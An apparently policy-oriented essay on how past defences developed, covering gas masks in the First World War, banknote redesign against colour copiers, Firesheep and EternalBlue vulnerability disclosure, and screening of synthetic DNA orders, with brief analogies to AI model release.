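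Armies responded to mustard gas with better drill and treatment, and spread bleaching powder on contaminated ground. Masks still prevented many deaths by protecting the lungs, but most soldiers had no comparable protection for their skin in the sixteen months before the armistice. The British captured a stock of German mustard gas shells and fired them at Cambrai in November 1917, but having samples of the weapon did not lead to an adequate defence.

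Civilians near the front were exposed too. French authorities distributed goggles and masks through town halls and sent doctors and nurses to show people how to use them. People in Armentières had masks and shelters but didn't yet know the particular dangers of mustard gas. German shelling there in July 1917 caused 675 civilian casualties, including 86 deaths.

### Casualties and the credit due to masks

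British figures show how the pattern of injury changed during the war. The second and third periods overlap slightly.

| Period | Main gas | British casualties | Deaths | Share fatal |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April–May 1915 | Chlorine | 7,000 | 350 | 5% |
| December 1915–August 1916 | Chlorine and phosgene clouds | 4,204 | 1,008 | 24% |
| July 1916–July 1917 | Various | 8,806 | 532 | 6% |
| July 1917–November 1918 | Mostly mustard gas | 160,526 | 4,086 | 2.5% |

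The figure for spring 1915 is much too low, because nobody counted the men who died of gas on the battlefield in the first attacks. At Hill 60, near Ypres, the British official history recorded 90 men who died before they could reach a dressing station and 58 more who died among the 207 who did, or about half of the 297 victims. *The Use of Poison Gases in the First World War* gives the official British total for the whole war as 180,983 casualties and 6,062 deaths, which is therefore probably an underestimate.

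The fall from 24% to 2.5% does not by itself show that masks worked, because most of the later casualties came from mustard gas, which injured far more people than it killed. The number of deaths rose. Clouds of the older gases still killed many of the people they injured. In the last German cloud attack on the French, on 1 July 1917, 136 of the 450 casualties died, or 30%.

The share of casualties who died is also a poor measure of a mask, because a soldier fully protected by a mask never becomes a casualty. The share of all exposed soldiers who died would be a better measure. For three attacks in December 1915 and April 1916, British medical officers estimated that 4.1% of the troops involved became casualties and 0.73% died. There is no equivalent figure for unprotected troops at Ypres, so nobody can calculate how many lives the masks saved.

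The better evidence for masks comes from comparing soldiers in similar conditions, such as those at Hulluch, where men with the small box respirator did better than those without it. Medical care probably contributed less than masks. British medical historians concluded that oxygen and bloodletting may have saved a small fraction of the gas casualties who would otherwise have died.

Comparisons between armies are harder still. Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* reproduces these estimates, from which the fatal shares follow:

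| Army | Gas casualties | Deaths | Share fatal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| British Empire | 188,706 | 8,109 | 4.3% |
| France | 190,000 | 8,000 | 4.2% |
| Germany | 200,000 | 9,000 | 4.5% |
| United States | 72,807 | 1,462 | 2.0% |
| Italy | 60,000 | 4,627 | 7.7% |
| Austria-Hungary | 100,000 | 3,000 | 3.0% |
| Russia | 475,340 | 56,000 | 11.8% |

Gas casualty totals are uncertain even for armies with relatively good records. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online gives only 130,000 casualties for France and 107,000 for Germany. The historian L. F. Haber thought the usual estimates for Russia were probably too high, but concluded that nobody would ever know the true number.

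The high share of Russian gas casualties who died fits the evidence that masks came late, but it does not measure the effect of that delay. Russia stopped fighting at the end of 1917, so its army missed the mustard gas shelling of 1918, which lowered the fatal share in the west by adding huge numbers of non-fatal casualties. During the period of cloud attacks in 1915 and 1916, the fatal share among recorded British casualties was about twice the Russian figure for the whole war.

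The dates of issue are therefore firmer evidence than the death rates. The British army equipped all its soldiers against chlorine in eleven weeks because one authority could order a mask, have it made in millions and make everyone carry it. That head start helped against phosgene, which also entered through the lungs. Against mustard gas, the army had a much better mask but no adequate defence for the skin. This is a warning about carry-over, the degree to which a defence against a weaker version works against a stronger one.

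## Colour copiers and the redesign of banknotes

American officials acted on a forecast about colour copiers, whereas the armies of 1915 dismissed warnings about gas until chlorine had killed soldiers. From the early 1980s the officials paid for studies of how the machines could help counterfeiters. They took years to add new security features to banknotes, but did so while copied notes were still a small part of the counterfeiting problem.

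### Counterfeiting as a casual crime

Counterfeiting used to require skill, special equipment and a lot of money. According to the National Academies, about a third of US paper money was fake in 1863. The Secret Service, founded two years later, brought counterfeiting under control, partly because a few counterfeiters made most of the fake notes, using equipment and materials that agents could trace. In 1992, 90% of counterfeit notes still came from lithography, a commercial printing process. Counterfeiters had to print large batches to recover their costs, which helped agents trace the notes.

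Colour copiers threatened to remove both advantages. The government asked the National Research Council, the Academies' advisory arm, to assess the danger. The council's report, *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993), describes a hypothetical office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars. At the end of the day he copies a banknote and tries the copy in a change machine. If it works, he may do it again from time to time, with no pattern that would help anyone catch him.

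Early counterfeiting with ink-jet machines looked much like this. The Secret Service had seen only a few ink-jet notes before October 1992, but between then and June 1993 it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases. In 41 of the 115 cases involving $20 notes, the counterfeiter passed only one or two.

### The forecast of 1985

In 1985 only two companies sold colour copiers, for more than $40,000 each. That year a committee of the National Research Council predicted that high-quality copiers, and scanners linked to printers, would become much more widely available within five years. It urged the government to start redesigning banknotes at once, so that defences would be in place by the end of the decade. A second committee repeated the advice in 1987.

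Prices then fell much as the committees expected. The average office colour copier cost $36,000 in 1987, but by 1992 one model sold for $13,500. The 1993 committee expected ink-jet printers to cost $1,000 or less by 1995. High prices had worked somewhat like an unplanned staged release, because officials could study the machines for years before most potential counterfeiters could afford one.

The committees of the 1980s also correctly judged that printers attached to computers would become a greater threat than copiers. But the National Research Council's *Is That Real?* (2006) said that the low cost of high quality had been especially difficult to predict.

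By 1993 there was some evidence of the danger. Copiers and printers had produced about $1 million in counterfeit notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. The National Research Council calculated that if the amount kept doubling every year, it would reach $1.6 billion to $2 billion in 2000. Its committee meant this as an illustration and expected the government to act long before then, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of what would have happened without new defences.

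### Years from forecast to new notes

The first redesigned notes, the 1990 series, had microprinting, lettering too small for most copiers of the time to reproduce, and a security thread inside the paper. A copier records reflected light, so it misses the thread, which people can see only by holding the note up to a light.

| Defence | Date | Years after the 1985 report |
|---|---:|---:|
| First notes with a thread and microprinting | 1991 | 6 |
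| Thread in about half of $50 and $100 notes in circulation | 1993 | 8 |
| First notes with a watermark and colour-shifting ink | 1996 | 11 |
| Copy-blocking system for personal computers | 2004 | 19 |

The paper supplier expected to have the thread ready within two years of the government's go-ahead, but it took a year longer because it had trouble meeting the specifications in large-scale production. That dates the go-ahead to about 1988, so the government probably took as long to decide to add the thread as the supplier took to produce it.

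Such delays were normal. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which makes American banknotes, told the National Research Council that a new feature usually took two to five years from decision to finished note. Specifications and tests took one or two years, competitive contracting took up to two, and preparing for production took another year. Upgrading an existing feature took only about a year. The 1993 committee therefore wanted designs that left room for additions. It also suggested putting some features on notes secretly and announcing them only when counterfeiters had learned to copy the others.

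The committee warned that microprinting would protect notes only temporarily, because ordinary machines were approaching the resolution needed to copy it. The 1996 series added a watermark, colour-shifting ink and a larger, off-centre portrait. The 1985 committee had recommended a watermark for the first redesign, but it took 11 years to appear.

The new designs made counterfeits easier to spot. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) cites experiments in which people were better at detecting counterfeits of the new notes than of the old ones, with the greatest improvement for $100 notes.

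### Copier makers as a chokepoint

Security features help only if somebody checks them. Cashiers often only glanced at notes, and anyone who reported a counterfeit lost its face value. The 1993 committee thought the simplest defence was to stop machines from copying banknotes.

Some copiers could already recognise banknotes and refuse to copy them, but they stored only a limited number of designs, and many machines had no such protection. The committee wanted countries to agree on a distinctive feature that every machine could detect. One marking used for this purpose is the EURion constellation, a pattern of small circles printed on various banknotes. According to *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*, most modern copiers also add a code, invisible in ordinary light, that can link a copy to the machine that made it.

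Personal computers needed another system. In the early 1990s the central banks of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, set up a study group on copiers and scanners. The G10 banks authorised work on a blocking system for computers in May 2000, and a group of central banks introduced it in 2004. Currency News describes its main component as a digital watermark from the company Digimarc, hidden in the artwork of the note. Equipment or software that detects the watermark stops any attempt to reproduce the note and alerts the user. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which runs the system, says several leading hardware and software makers adopted it voluntarily.

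These makers were a useful chokepoint because a few companies supplied a very large number of people. In 1992, 21 companies manufactured colour copiers and printers, and the 1993 committee expected them to sell more than two million new machines in the United States in 1995. A change at the factory could protect against every later buyer without their cooperation. Central banks had to negotiate with a few dozen companies at most, and the companies gave up little because few honest customers need to copy money. Firms that make synthetic DNA have a similar opportunity to screen orders.

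Manufacturers could make it harder for an ordinary owner of a colour copier to copy a banknote, though not everyone expected them to have this much influence. May (1993), in *Color Copier, Scanners, and Countereiting*, quotes Paul Baclace, another contributor to a cryptography mailing list, who called colour copiers "a technology that cannot be controlled" and said the government used warnings and threats instead. Baclace was right that the government could not keep people from owning copiers.

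In 2006 the National Research Council concluded that simple copy protection might deter an opportunist but would not stop a determined criminal, because ways to get around it were increasingly available online.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has a comparable chokepoint. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests much as a copier maker can, but it loses that control once anyone can download the weights.

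### How much the defences achieved

Casual counterfeiting did become more common relative to other kinds. Digital equipment produced less than 1% of the counterfeit notes detected in the United States in 1995 and 54% in 2005. The 1995 figure seems low, given that copiers and printers produced $6 million to $8 million in counterfeit notes in 1992. It may leave out notes from older, non-digital copiers.

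Yet the total value of counterfeits stayed small. In 2005 people passed about $61 million in counterfeit dollars worldwide, less than 0.01% of the value of American currency in circulation. Police seized other notes before anyone could spend them, which brought the total to about $96 million, far below the $1.6 billion in the committee's illustration. But the amount passed within the United States grew from $20 million in 1993 to $56 million in 2005, before allowing for inflation or the growth of currency in use.

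It is hard to tell how much each defence contributed. The blocking system for computers had been in use for only about a year by 2005, so it probably had little effect on that year's figures. The National Research Council credits police work and diplomacy for the fall in seizures of counterfeit dollars abroad, from $350 million in 1995 to $20 million in 2005. The Secret Service had helped shut down large counterfeiting operations, particularly in Colombia.

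Other countries had access to similar copiers and printers, but their counterfeiting rates varied widely. The Research Council estimates 5 counterfeits per million notes for the dollar, 65 for the euro, 160 for the British pound and 1,000 for the Canadian dollar. The many $1 notes, which few people bother to counterfeit, lower the American average, but even for $100 notes the rate was only about 30 per million. Canada's central bank took part in the same international effort to block copying, so that effort alone cannot explain the low American rate.

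Canada's experience also suggests that counterfeiting can damage confidence long before it causes large economic losses. When counterfeits reached 300 per million Canadian $100 notes, up to 11% of merchants stopped accepting $100 notes.

Counterfeiters could also avoid the new features by copying an older design, because the United States has never recalled its old notes. High-denomination notes are more tempting to counterfeit, but their old designs were the slowest to be replaced because these notes stay in circulation longer.

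Professionals could also imitate the new features. Within 18 months of the thread's introduction, a skilled counterfeiter had passed a note with an imitation thread pasted onto it. The 1993 committee had expected that new features could only delay a determined professional, though it thought most casual counterfeiters would give up if copying a note took several extra steps.

In 2007 the National Research Council predicted that features relying on a flat printed image would eventually stop deterring even casual counterfeiters. Its committee recommended research into special materials and optical devices, some of which would need more than seven years of development. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing had no such research programme.

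In the meantime, the people who accepted counterfeit notes bore the losses. They were usually retailers or service providers, and the authorities took the notes without compensating them. Total losses were small, but a single fake $100 note could be expensive for a small shop.

The growth of electronic payments may also have reduced counterfeiting, since some people who might once have counterfeited money may have found card fraud more profitable. Credit card fraud caused more than $750 million in losses in the United States in 2004, about 12 times the value of counterfeit dollars passed worldwide the following year. The value of American notes in circulation was still growing by about 6.5% a year in 2005, but electronic payments already handled far more money.

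## Published hacking tools and a leaked exploit: Firesheep and EternalBlue

Copier makers built protection into their machines after central banks asked for it, but software companies have often left known flaws in place for years. Some security researchers have published tools that exploit these flaws, hoping to shame the companies into fixing them. In October 2010 one such tool, Firesheep, let anyone on an open Wi-Fi network take over other people's logged-in accounts. Facebook began offering protection three months later and made it the default for everyone by July 2013. EternalBlue, an exploit that leaked from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2017, is a less encouraging case. Microsoft issued a free patch, but many organisations still had not installed it 59 days later, when attackers used the exploit to disrupt hospitals.

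### SATAN and the argument over full disclosure

People had the same argument in April 1995, when Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked the computers on a network for known weaknesses. Both administrators and intruders could use it. Critics predicted a wave of break-ins, and Farmer lost his job at the computer maker Silicon Graphics. The predicted break-ins did not come, and programmers soon wrote tools that warned administrators when somebody scanned their networks with SATAN.

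But the weaknesses remained. In December 1996 Farmer published a survey of about 2,200 computers. Nearly two-thirds of those belonging to banks, newspapers and other prominent organisations had potentially serious weaknesses, about twice the rate among computers he picked at random.

Supporters of full disclosure want researchers to publish the details of a flaw at once, sometimes with working code, even if no patch exists. They argue that this lets users protect themselves and pushes the software's maker to act. Opponents answer that it leaves users defenceless until a patch arrives. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes after a set time, often 90 days.

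### Why accounts were exposed

Firesheep was an add-on for the Firefox browser. Eric Butler, a programmer, and Ian Gallagher, a security consultant, presented it at a hacker conference in San Diego. It relied on the way websites keep people logged in. After a user enters a password, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. Anyone with a copy of the cookie can act as that user.

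Most big sites encrypted the password but sent the session cookie unencrypted, so other people on an open wireless network could read it. *Gathering session cookies with Firesheep* (Edge, 2010) described protecting only the login screen as fairly standard.

The remedy was to encrypt the whole visit with HTTPS, the secure version of the protocol that connects browsers to websites. Butler and Gallagher noted in *Firesheep* (2010) that the underlying technology dated from 1994 and that companies had ignored the problem for years. Researchers had published papers and tools about the problem since at least 2004. According to Butler, in *Firesheep, a day later*, further tools followed in 2007, 2008 and 2009, the last aimed at Facebook. Each attracted some press coverage and was used mostly by technical people, but very little changed.

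Firesheep did the same thing with a simpler interface. People downloaded it over 129,000 times in little more than a day, and almost 920,000 times by early December. Butler said he released it because the problem had been "talked about to death" and popular sites still hadn't fixed it (quoted in Krebs, 2010).

The earlier tools are a useful comparison with Firesheep because they revealed the same weakness to the same companies. They suggest that publishing a flaw may achieve little while only experts can exploit it. Firesheep got attention because a novice could use it, but this also greatly increased the number of potential attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about ready-made code therefore applies to the ease of use that made the release persuasive.

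Some of the response targeted the tool rather than the weakness it exploited. Antivirus companies began to detect Firesheep, and another add-on warned users if somebody nearby was running it. News sites told readers to avoid open Wi-Fi. Butler and Gallagher thought this advice was mistaken, because older tools could intercept the same traffic on many password-protected networks. Only the websites could fix the problem properly.

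### When the large sites encrypted their traffic

The large sites usually offered encryption as an option before making it the default.

| Service | Encryption of the whole visit offered | Made the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | July 2013 |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |
| Yahoo Mail | January 2013 | January 2014 |

Gmail had switched to encryption by default nine months before Firesheep appeared, so Firesheep did not cause that change. Gmail's switch also weakened the common excuse that encrypting everything would slow a large service too much. Yahoo announced default encryption in October 2013, three years after Firesheep and after newspapers had reported that the NSA was collecting address books from email services.

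Facebook is the best candidate for a site that changed because of Firesheep. Rice (2011), in *Building More Secure Applications for Users*, announced an HTTPS option on 26 January and said it would keep activity private on public Wi-Fi. The same day, The Next Web's *Facebook gets more secure with HTTPS and a smart, social photo test* (2011) connected the change to worries about Firesheep. SiliconANGLE's *Facebook HTTPS Now Works, but Forgot SSL Authentication* (2011) reported that the first version stopped tools like Firesheep from stealing accounts but did not fully protect users.

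However, Facebook had another urgent reason to act that month. Willison (2011) quotes a report that by 5 January somebody was stealing "an entire country's worth of passwords" in Tunisia, where protesters were about to overthrow the president. Facebook used HTTPS in its response, according to eWeek's *Facebook Pushes Social Authentication, HTTPS to Bolster Security*. Encrypting the whole site helped against both Firesheep and the Tunisian attack, so we can't tell from the timing of the announcement how much each influenced Facebook.

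Most Facebook users remained unprotected while HTTPS was optional. Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook switches on secure browsing for all users* reported that about 35% had turned it on by the third quarter of 2012. Dark Reading's *Facebook Adopts Secure Web Pages By Default* reported that Facebook then began turning it on for users, starting in North America. By the end of July 2013, Facebook encrypted virtually all traffic to its main site and 80% of traffic to its mobile site. The remaining unencrypted traffic came mainly from phones and mobile networks that did not fully support HTTPS.

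Part of this delay had technical causes. Browsers would not show unencrypted games and other outside applications inside an encrypted page, so Facebook gave the developers of these applications 150 days to upgrade them. Encryption also added exchanges between browser and server at the start of a connection. Facebook's *Secure browsing by default* (2013) estimated the extra wait at about 40 milliseconds in Vancouver but up to 600 in Jakarta, and the company set up servers closer to distant users to reduce it. Public pressure could encourage Facebook to start this work, but the work would still take time. Firesheep was also not the only source of pressure. Cluley recalls in *Facebook (finally) turns on HTTPS secure browsing by default* that he and colleagues at the security company Sophos wrote an open letter in April 2011 asking for encryption by default.

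Firesheep probably helped get Facebook to offer optional encryption sooner. There is weaker evidence that it caused Facebook to turn encryption on by default two and a half years later. Nobody has a reliable count of the accounts people hijacked with Firesheep, so nobody can say whether the earlier protection was worth the harm.

### Whether publication makes companies patch faster

Studies of hundreds of flaws can show more about disclosure than one famous tool can. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, and SecurityFocus, a public source of information on such flaws. It used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a software maker will release a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so.

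Disclosure multiplied this chance by nearly two and a half. If the chance stayed constant over time, a patch for a public flaw would take, on average, a little over 40% as long as a patch for a secret one. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT disclosed, and open-source projects patched faster than companies that kept their code private. An earlier version of the research, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), found a similar effect. Disclosure made a patch 137% more likely, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by an estimated 29 days, or slightly less.

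The Shape of Code (2016), a blog about software research, replotted the 2001–2003 data and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up patches. Its chart compared how long public and private flaws went unpatched. Such a simple comparison can mislead if researchers report the most serious flaws privately, since makers hurry to fix those anyway. The hazard model is better evidence because it accounts for severity, though it could still miss other differences between published and private flaws.

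### Whether publication brings more attacks

Faster patches are only half of the question. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, began with a simple model of an attacker's choice. Let n be the share of computers that contain a flaw, and θ the share whose owners have patched it. An attack on a random computer then succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Suppose an attacker can launch at most κ attacks, gains ρ from each success, pays c for each attempt, and must first spend C₀ to obtain a working exploit. Attacking is worthwhile if

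κ[ρn(1 − θ) − c] > C₀.

Publishing a flaw tells more attackers about it, but also prompts users to take precautions, which lowers n. A patch raises θ as people install it, but attackers can learn from the patch what it repairs, which lowers C₀. The model does not determine which effect is larger. In the model, a ready-made tool differs from a written warning because it cuts C₀ to almost nothing for everyone who downloads it.

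The researchers used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, to measure the net effect. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a honeypot, so attacks on it are easy to recognise. The researchers recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003 and matched it to 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. At the start, 210 of these flaws were public with a patch, 80 were public without one, and 38 were still secret.

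On average, flaws with patches attracted the most attacks. The pattern over time was more complicated:

- Attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until someone published it, then fell quickly.
- A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, though they gradually increased again.
- A patch for a flaw that nobody had published caused a sudden rise in attacks, followed by a gradual decline.

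The sudden rise matters because software makers usually prefer to disclose a flaw and its fix together. This gives users the best chance to protect themselves, but attackers also learn about the flaw and may exploit it before users install the patch.

Honeypots are limited evidence because they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation and measure attempted break-ins rather than successful ones. The results for secret flaws also depend on few cases, because only five of the 38 were still secret by the last period.

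*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed through more limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner after a flaw was reported, spread faster and reach more of the target population. A Temple University seminar summary, apparently of the same research, adds that the total volume of attacks did not change, and that attackers were more active early on but lost interest sooner.

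Arora and colleagues found that attacks fell quickly after a flaw was published, but Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure helped attacks spread. Part of the disagreement arises because Arora and colleagues' honeypot study followed flaws from secret to public, while Mitra and Ransbotham compared two ways of making a flaw public. If full disclosure makes attacks happen earlier without adding to them, attacks could spread fast at first and fall later. The findings still favour different policies, because publication looks protective in the first study and risky in the second.

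The same number of attacks can do more harm if they come earlier, when fewer people have installed a patch. So a disclosure policy has to weigh the days it saves in producing a patch against the days it gives attackers. In a 2004 theoretical paper, Arora, Telang and Xu concluded that neither secrecy nor immediate disclosure is best, and that a deadline can push a software maker to deliver the patch in time. Eric Rescorla, a security researcher, was more sceptical, arguing that finding and publishing flaws improved software too little to be worthwhile, and that many users had still not protected themselves weeks after a warning.

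Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes a more recent study, in which attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of 15 months, and defenders were ahead in the other six. It found that some companies don't or can't install a patch before attackers act, whether the patch or the exploit code comes out first. This limits what the research on makers' patching speed can establish, because a patch released 29 days sooner helps only the people who install it.

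### EternalBlue and the 59 days after the patch

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. According to press reports at the time, the NSA had used the exploit for years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Secrecy kept the exploit away from criminals for a while, but it also meant Microsoft could not fix the flaw.

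| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---:|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases a patch | 0 |
| 17 March | British health officials tell hospitals to install it | 3 |
| 14 April | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers publishes EternalBlue | 31 |
| 28 April | British health officials repeat their warning | 45 |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads around the world | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine | 105 |

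Microsoft's customers therefore had a month to install the patch before the exploit became public, and another four weeks before the first of the two large attacks. This accidentally resembled a defender-first release, because Microsoft learned of the flaw before criminals had the code. Microsoft fixed the flaw in time, but many of its customers did not install the patch before the attacks.

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer's files and demands money to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It would probably have affected many more if a security researcher had not stopped it that evening by activating a "kill switch" in the program, which defenders could not have counted on.

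NotPetya looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. It spread from Ukraine to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, and the White House later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. It came 46 days after WannaCry had given every organisation a clear reason to install the patch. But NotPetya is a less clear example of failure to patch, because it had other ways to spread within a network and could reach computers that the patch had protected from WannaCry.

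Attackers could also have learned about the flaw from the patch, and the honeypot study suggests that attacks often increase after a patch for a previously unknown flaw. Some attackers might therefore have built their own exploit without the Shadow Brokers. But the leak saved them that work, and they used a tool that a well-funded intelligence agency had already made.

### Why health service computers stayed unpatched

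WannaCry was the largest cyberattack England's National Health Service (NHS) had suffered, although it was not aimed at the NHS. *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 had problems because they shut down systems as a precaution or shared data with an infected trust. The attack also infected 595 general practices.

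NHS England identified 6,912 appointments cancelled because of the attack and, from that, estimated a total of about 19,500. The cancellations affected at least 139 patients who had been urgently referred for possible cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients and paid no ransom, but the health department did not know what the disruption cost.

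Old software was only a small part of the problem. Most of the infected devices used Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and trusts could have installed the March patch. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still used Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting. Some scanners had XP built in, and hospitals had to rely on the manufacturers to update them, often with poor support.

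Even trusts that could not patch had other ways to protect themselves. They could have isolated old equipment from the rest of the network, though staff might then have had to transfer information by hand. Managing their internet firewalls properly would have guarded them against infection whether or not they had patched. Amyas Morse, the head of the audit office, called WannaCry "relatively unsophisticated" and said basic security practice could have prevented it, as quoted in *NHS cyber attack*, an article by the ICO, the UK data protection regulator.

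A more important reason was that no national body made sure the trusts acted. NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems and gave security advice, sent the alerts of March and April but could not order trusts to follow them. The health department had no formal way to check which trusts had followed them. By the day of the attack, NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts that had volunteered, and none had passed. Its review found that organisations with good security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones did not.

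Trusts also tended to overestimate how ready they were and generally did not see cybersecurity as a risk to patients. NHS Digital thought the trusts had poorly understood the risk rather than neglected security. The National Audit Office found no clear link between whether a trust was infected and how inspectors rated its leadership, though before the attack inspectors had not focused on how leaders handled cybersecurity.

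Size seems to have mattered more. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 had more staff than the median trust. Some had grown through mergers and told auditors that it was difficult to combine computer systems and run many versions of Windows. WannaCry could also spread automatically between computers, so one missed machine in a large network could expose many others.

Warnings had come long before Microsoft's patch. In 2014 the government told trusts to make plans to stop using Windows XP by April 2015. Two official reviews in July 2016 said that cyberattacks could cut hospitals off from patient records, but the department did not publish its formal response until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. Trusts had also suffered smaller attacks. Northern Lincolnshire and Goole cancelled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack in October 2016, and WannaCry still infected it seven months later. This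 weakens the argument that people will learn to defend themselves by dealing with small harms first.

The NHS moved much faster once the attack had begun. That day, officials set up the system it had lacked for checking compliance, and asked trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or dealt with an infection. By Sunday evening, 44% of general practices had the necessary patches. Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP immediately after the attack. The NHS and Microsoft could have taken these measures weeks earlier, and several needed little more than an order and a way to check that people had followed it.

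Facebook controlled its servers, so it could protect its users by changing the default, without any action from them. Microsoft could write one patch for everyone, but it relied on hospitals, companies and equipment makers to install it.

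## Synthetic DNA and the screening of orders

Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse a dangerous order before shipping it, which gives them more control than Microsoft had over whether hospitals installed its patch for EternalBlue. Many biologists design DNA on a computer and order the physical material from a supplier, which can deliver it within days. In 2002 scientists publicly showed that they could make a virus this way. Suppliers agreed on common checks seven years later, and by late 2026 the United States still had no law requiring all of them to check their orders.

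### Three viruses and a slow response

In 2002 a team in New York made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2005 American researchers recreated the influenza virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. In 2018 a Canadian team published its synthesis of horsepox, a relative of smallpox. Each publication started an argument about whether scientists should do such work. Together they showed that guarding laboratory samples of a virus would not be enough if people could build the virus from ordered DNA.

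In 2006, after the work on the 1918 virus, a federal advisory board recommended that the American government develop standards for screening orders. Several large suppliers acted first, founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and adopting a voluntary shared protocol. The US health department issued guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

Horsepox had less visible effect. The health department asked for comments on revising its guidance in 2020 and finished the revision in 2023. Worries about AI then produced a quicker response than any of the viruses had. An executive order on AI in October 2023 called for a screening framework, and the White House published one six months later. From spring 2025, researchers with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, but a new executive order in May 2025 called for a revised framework within 90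 days. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

The early demonstrations therefore gave governments more than twenty years to prepare. They led to the screening of orders, but mainly by suppliers that chose to do it. There is no publicly known attack with a virus made from synthetic DNA, so governments have not faced the kind of pressure that chlorine attacks put on armies in 1915.

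### How a supplier checks an order

Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it would produce, with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It checks the protein as well because two different stretches of DNA can produce the same one. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the supplier also considers who is ordering, whether the institution is legitimate and whether the stated purpose is plausible. If the software flags an order, staff look into the customer more closely before deciding whether to fill it, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

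The first check depends on the quality of the database. Governments publish lists of dangerous organisms and toxins, but not of the sequences that make them dangerous, so the consortium had to compile its own. The software also raises false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes an evaluation of BLAST, a widely used search tool, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a dangerous sequence.

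Screening costs money, and DNA suppliers have much more to lose than copier makers did. Gammack, a supplier who wants regulation, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, and that a competitor who skips it may win the business.

### Gaps in coverage

Unlike colour copiers, synthetic DNA comes from more than 700 companies. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that just 69 of them have publicly identifiable screening. Others may screen without saying so, but researchers interviewed across 15 African countries said that their suppliers did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues think the usual reasons are cost and the lack of any national policy, rather than opposition to screening. A chokepoint with this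 many suppliers gives much weaker protection, because a customer whom one company refuses can try another.

Companies that screen orders also make mistakes. Zakaria and colleagues cite an undercover test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory placed orders that should have caused alarm. Of 38 suppliers, 36 filled them, including 12 of the 13 consortium members in the test. Those members had already agreed to a common protocol, so their mistakes are a worse problem than missing coverage.

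Some laboratories can now avoid suppliers by using a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on the premises. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the supplier Twist Bioscience and chair of the consortium, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that American policy encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers, much as DNA companies do. But that check happens when somebody buys the machine, and the owner can use it for years.

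### Binding rules at the end of 2026

The American policy of November 2026 closes several of these gaps for research that the government pays for. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
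- verify its customers and report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

A benchtop machine must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NIST will also test suppliers and software by trying to evade their screening, so the government no longer has to rely on a company's own claim that it screens. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years.

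The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to comply. A future president could also revise the policy. Two bills in Congress would go further. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes the Senate version, introduced in January 2026, which would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. Neither bill had passed by mid-November, although major American suppliers supported legislation covering the whole market.

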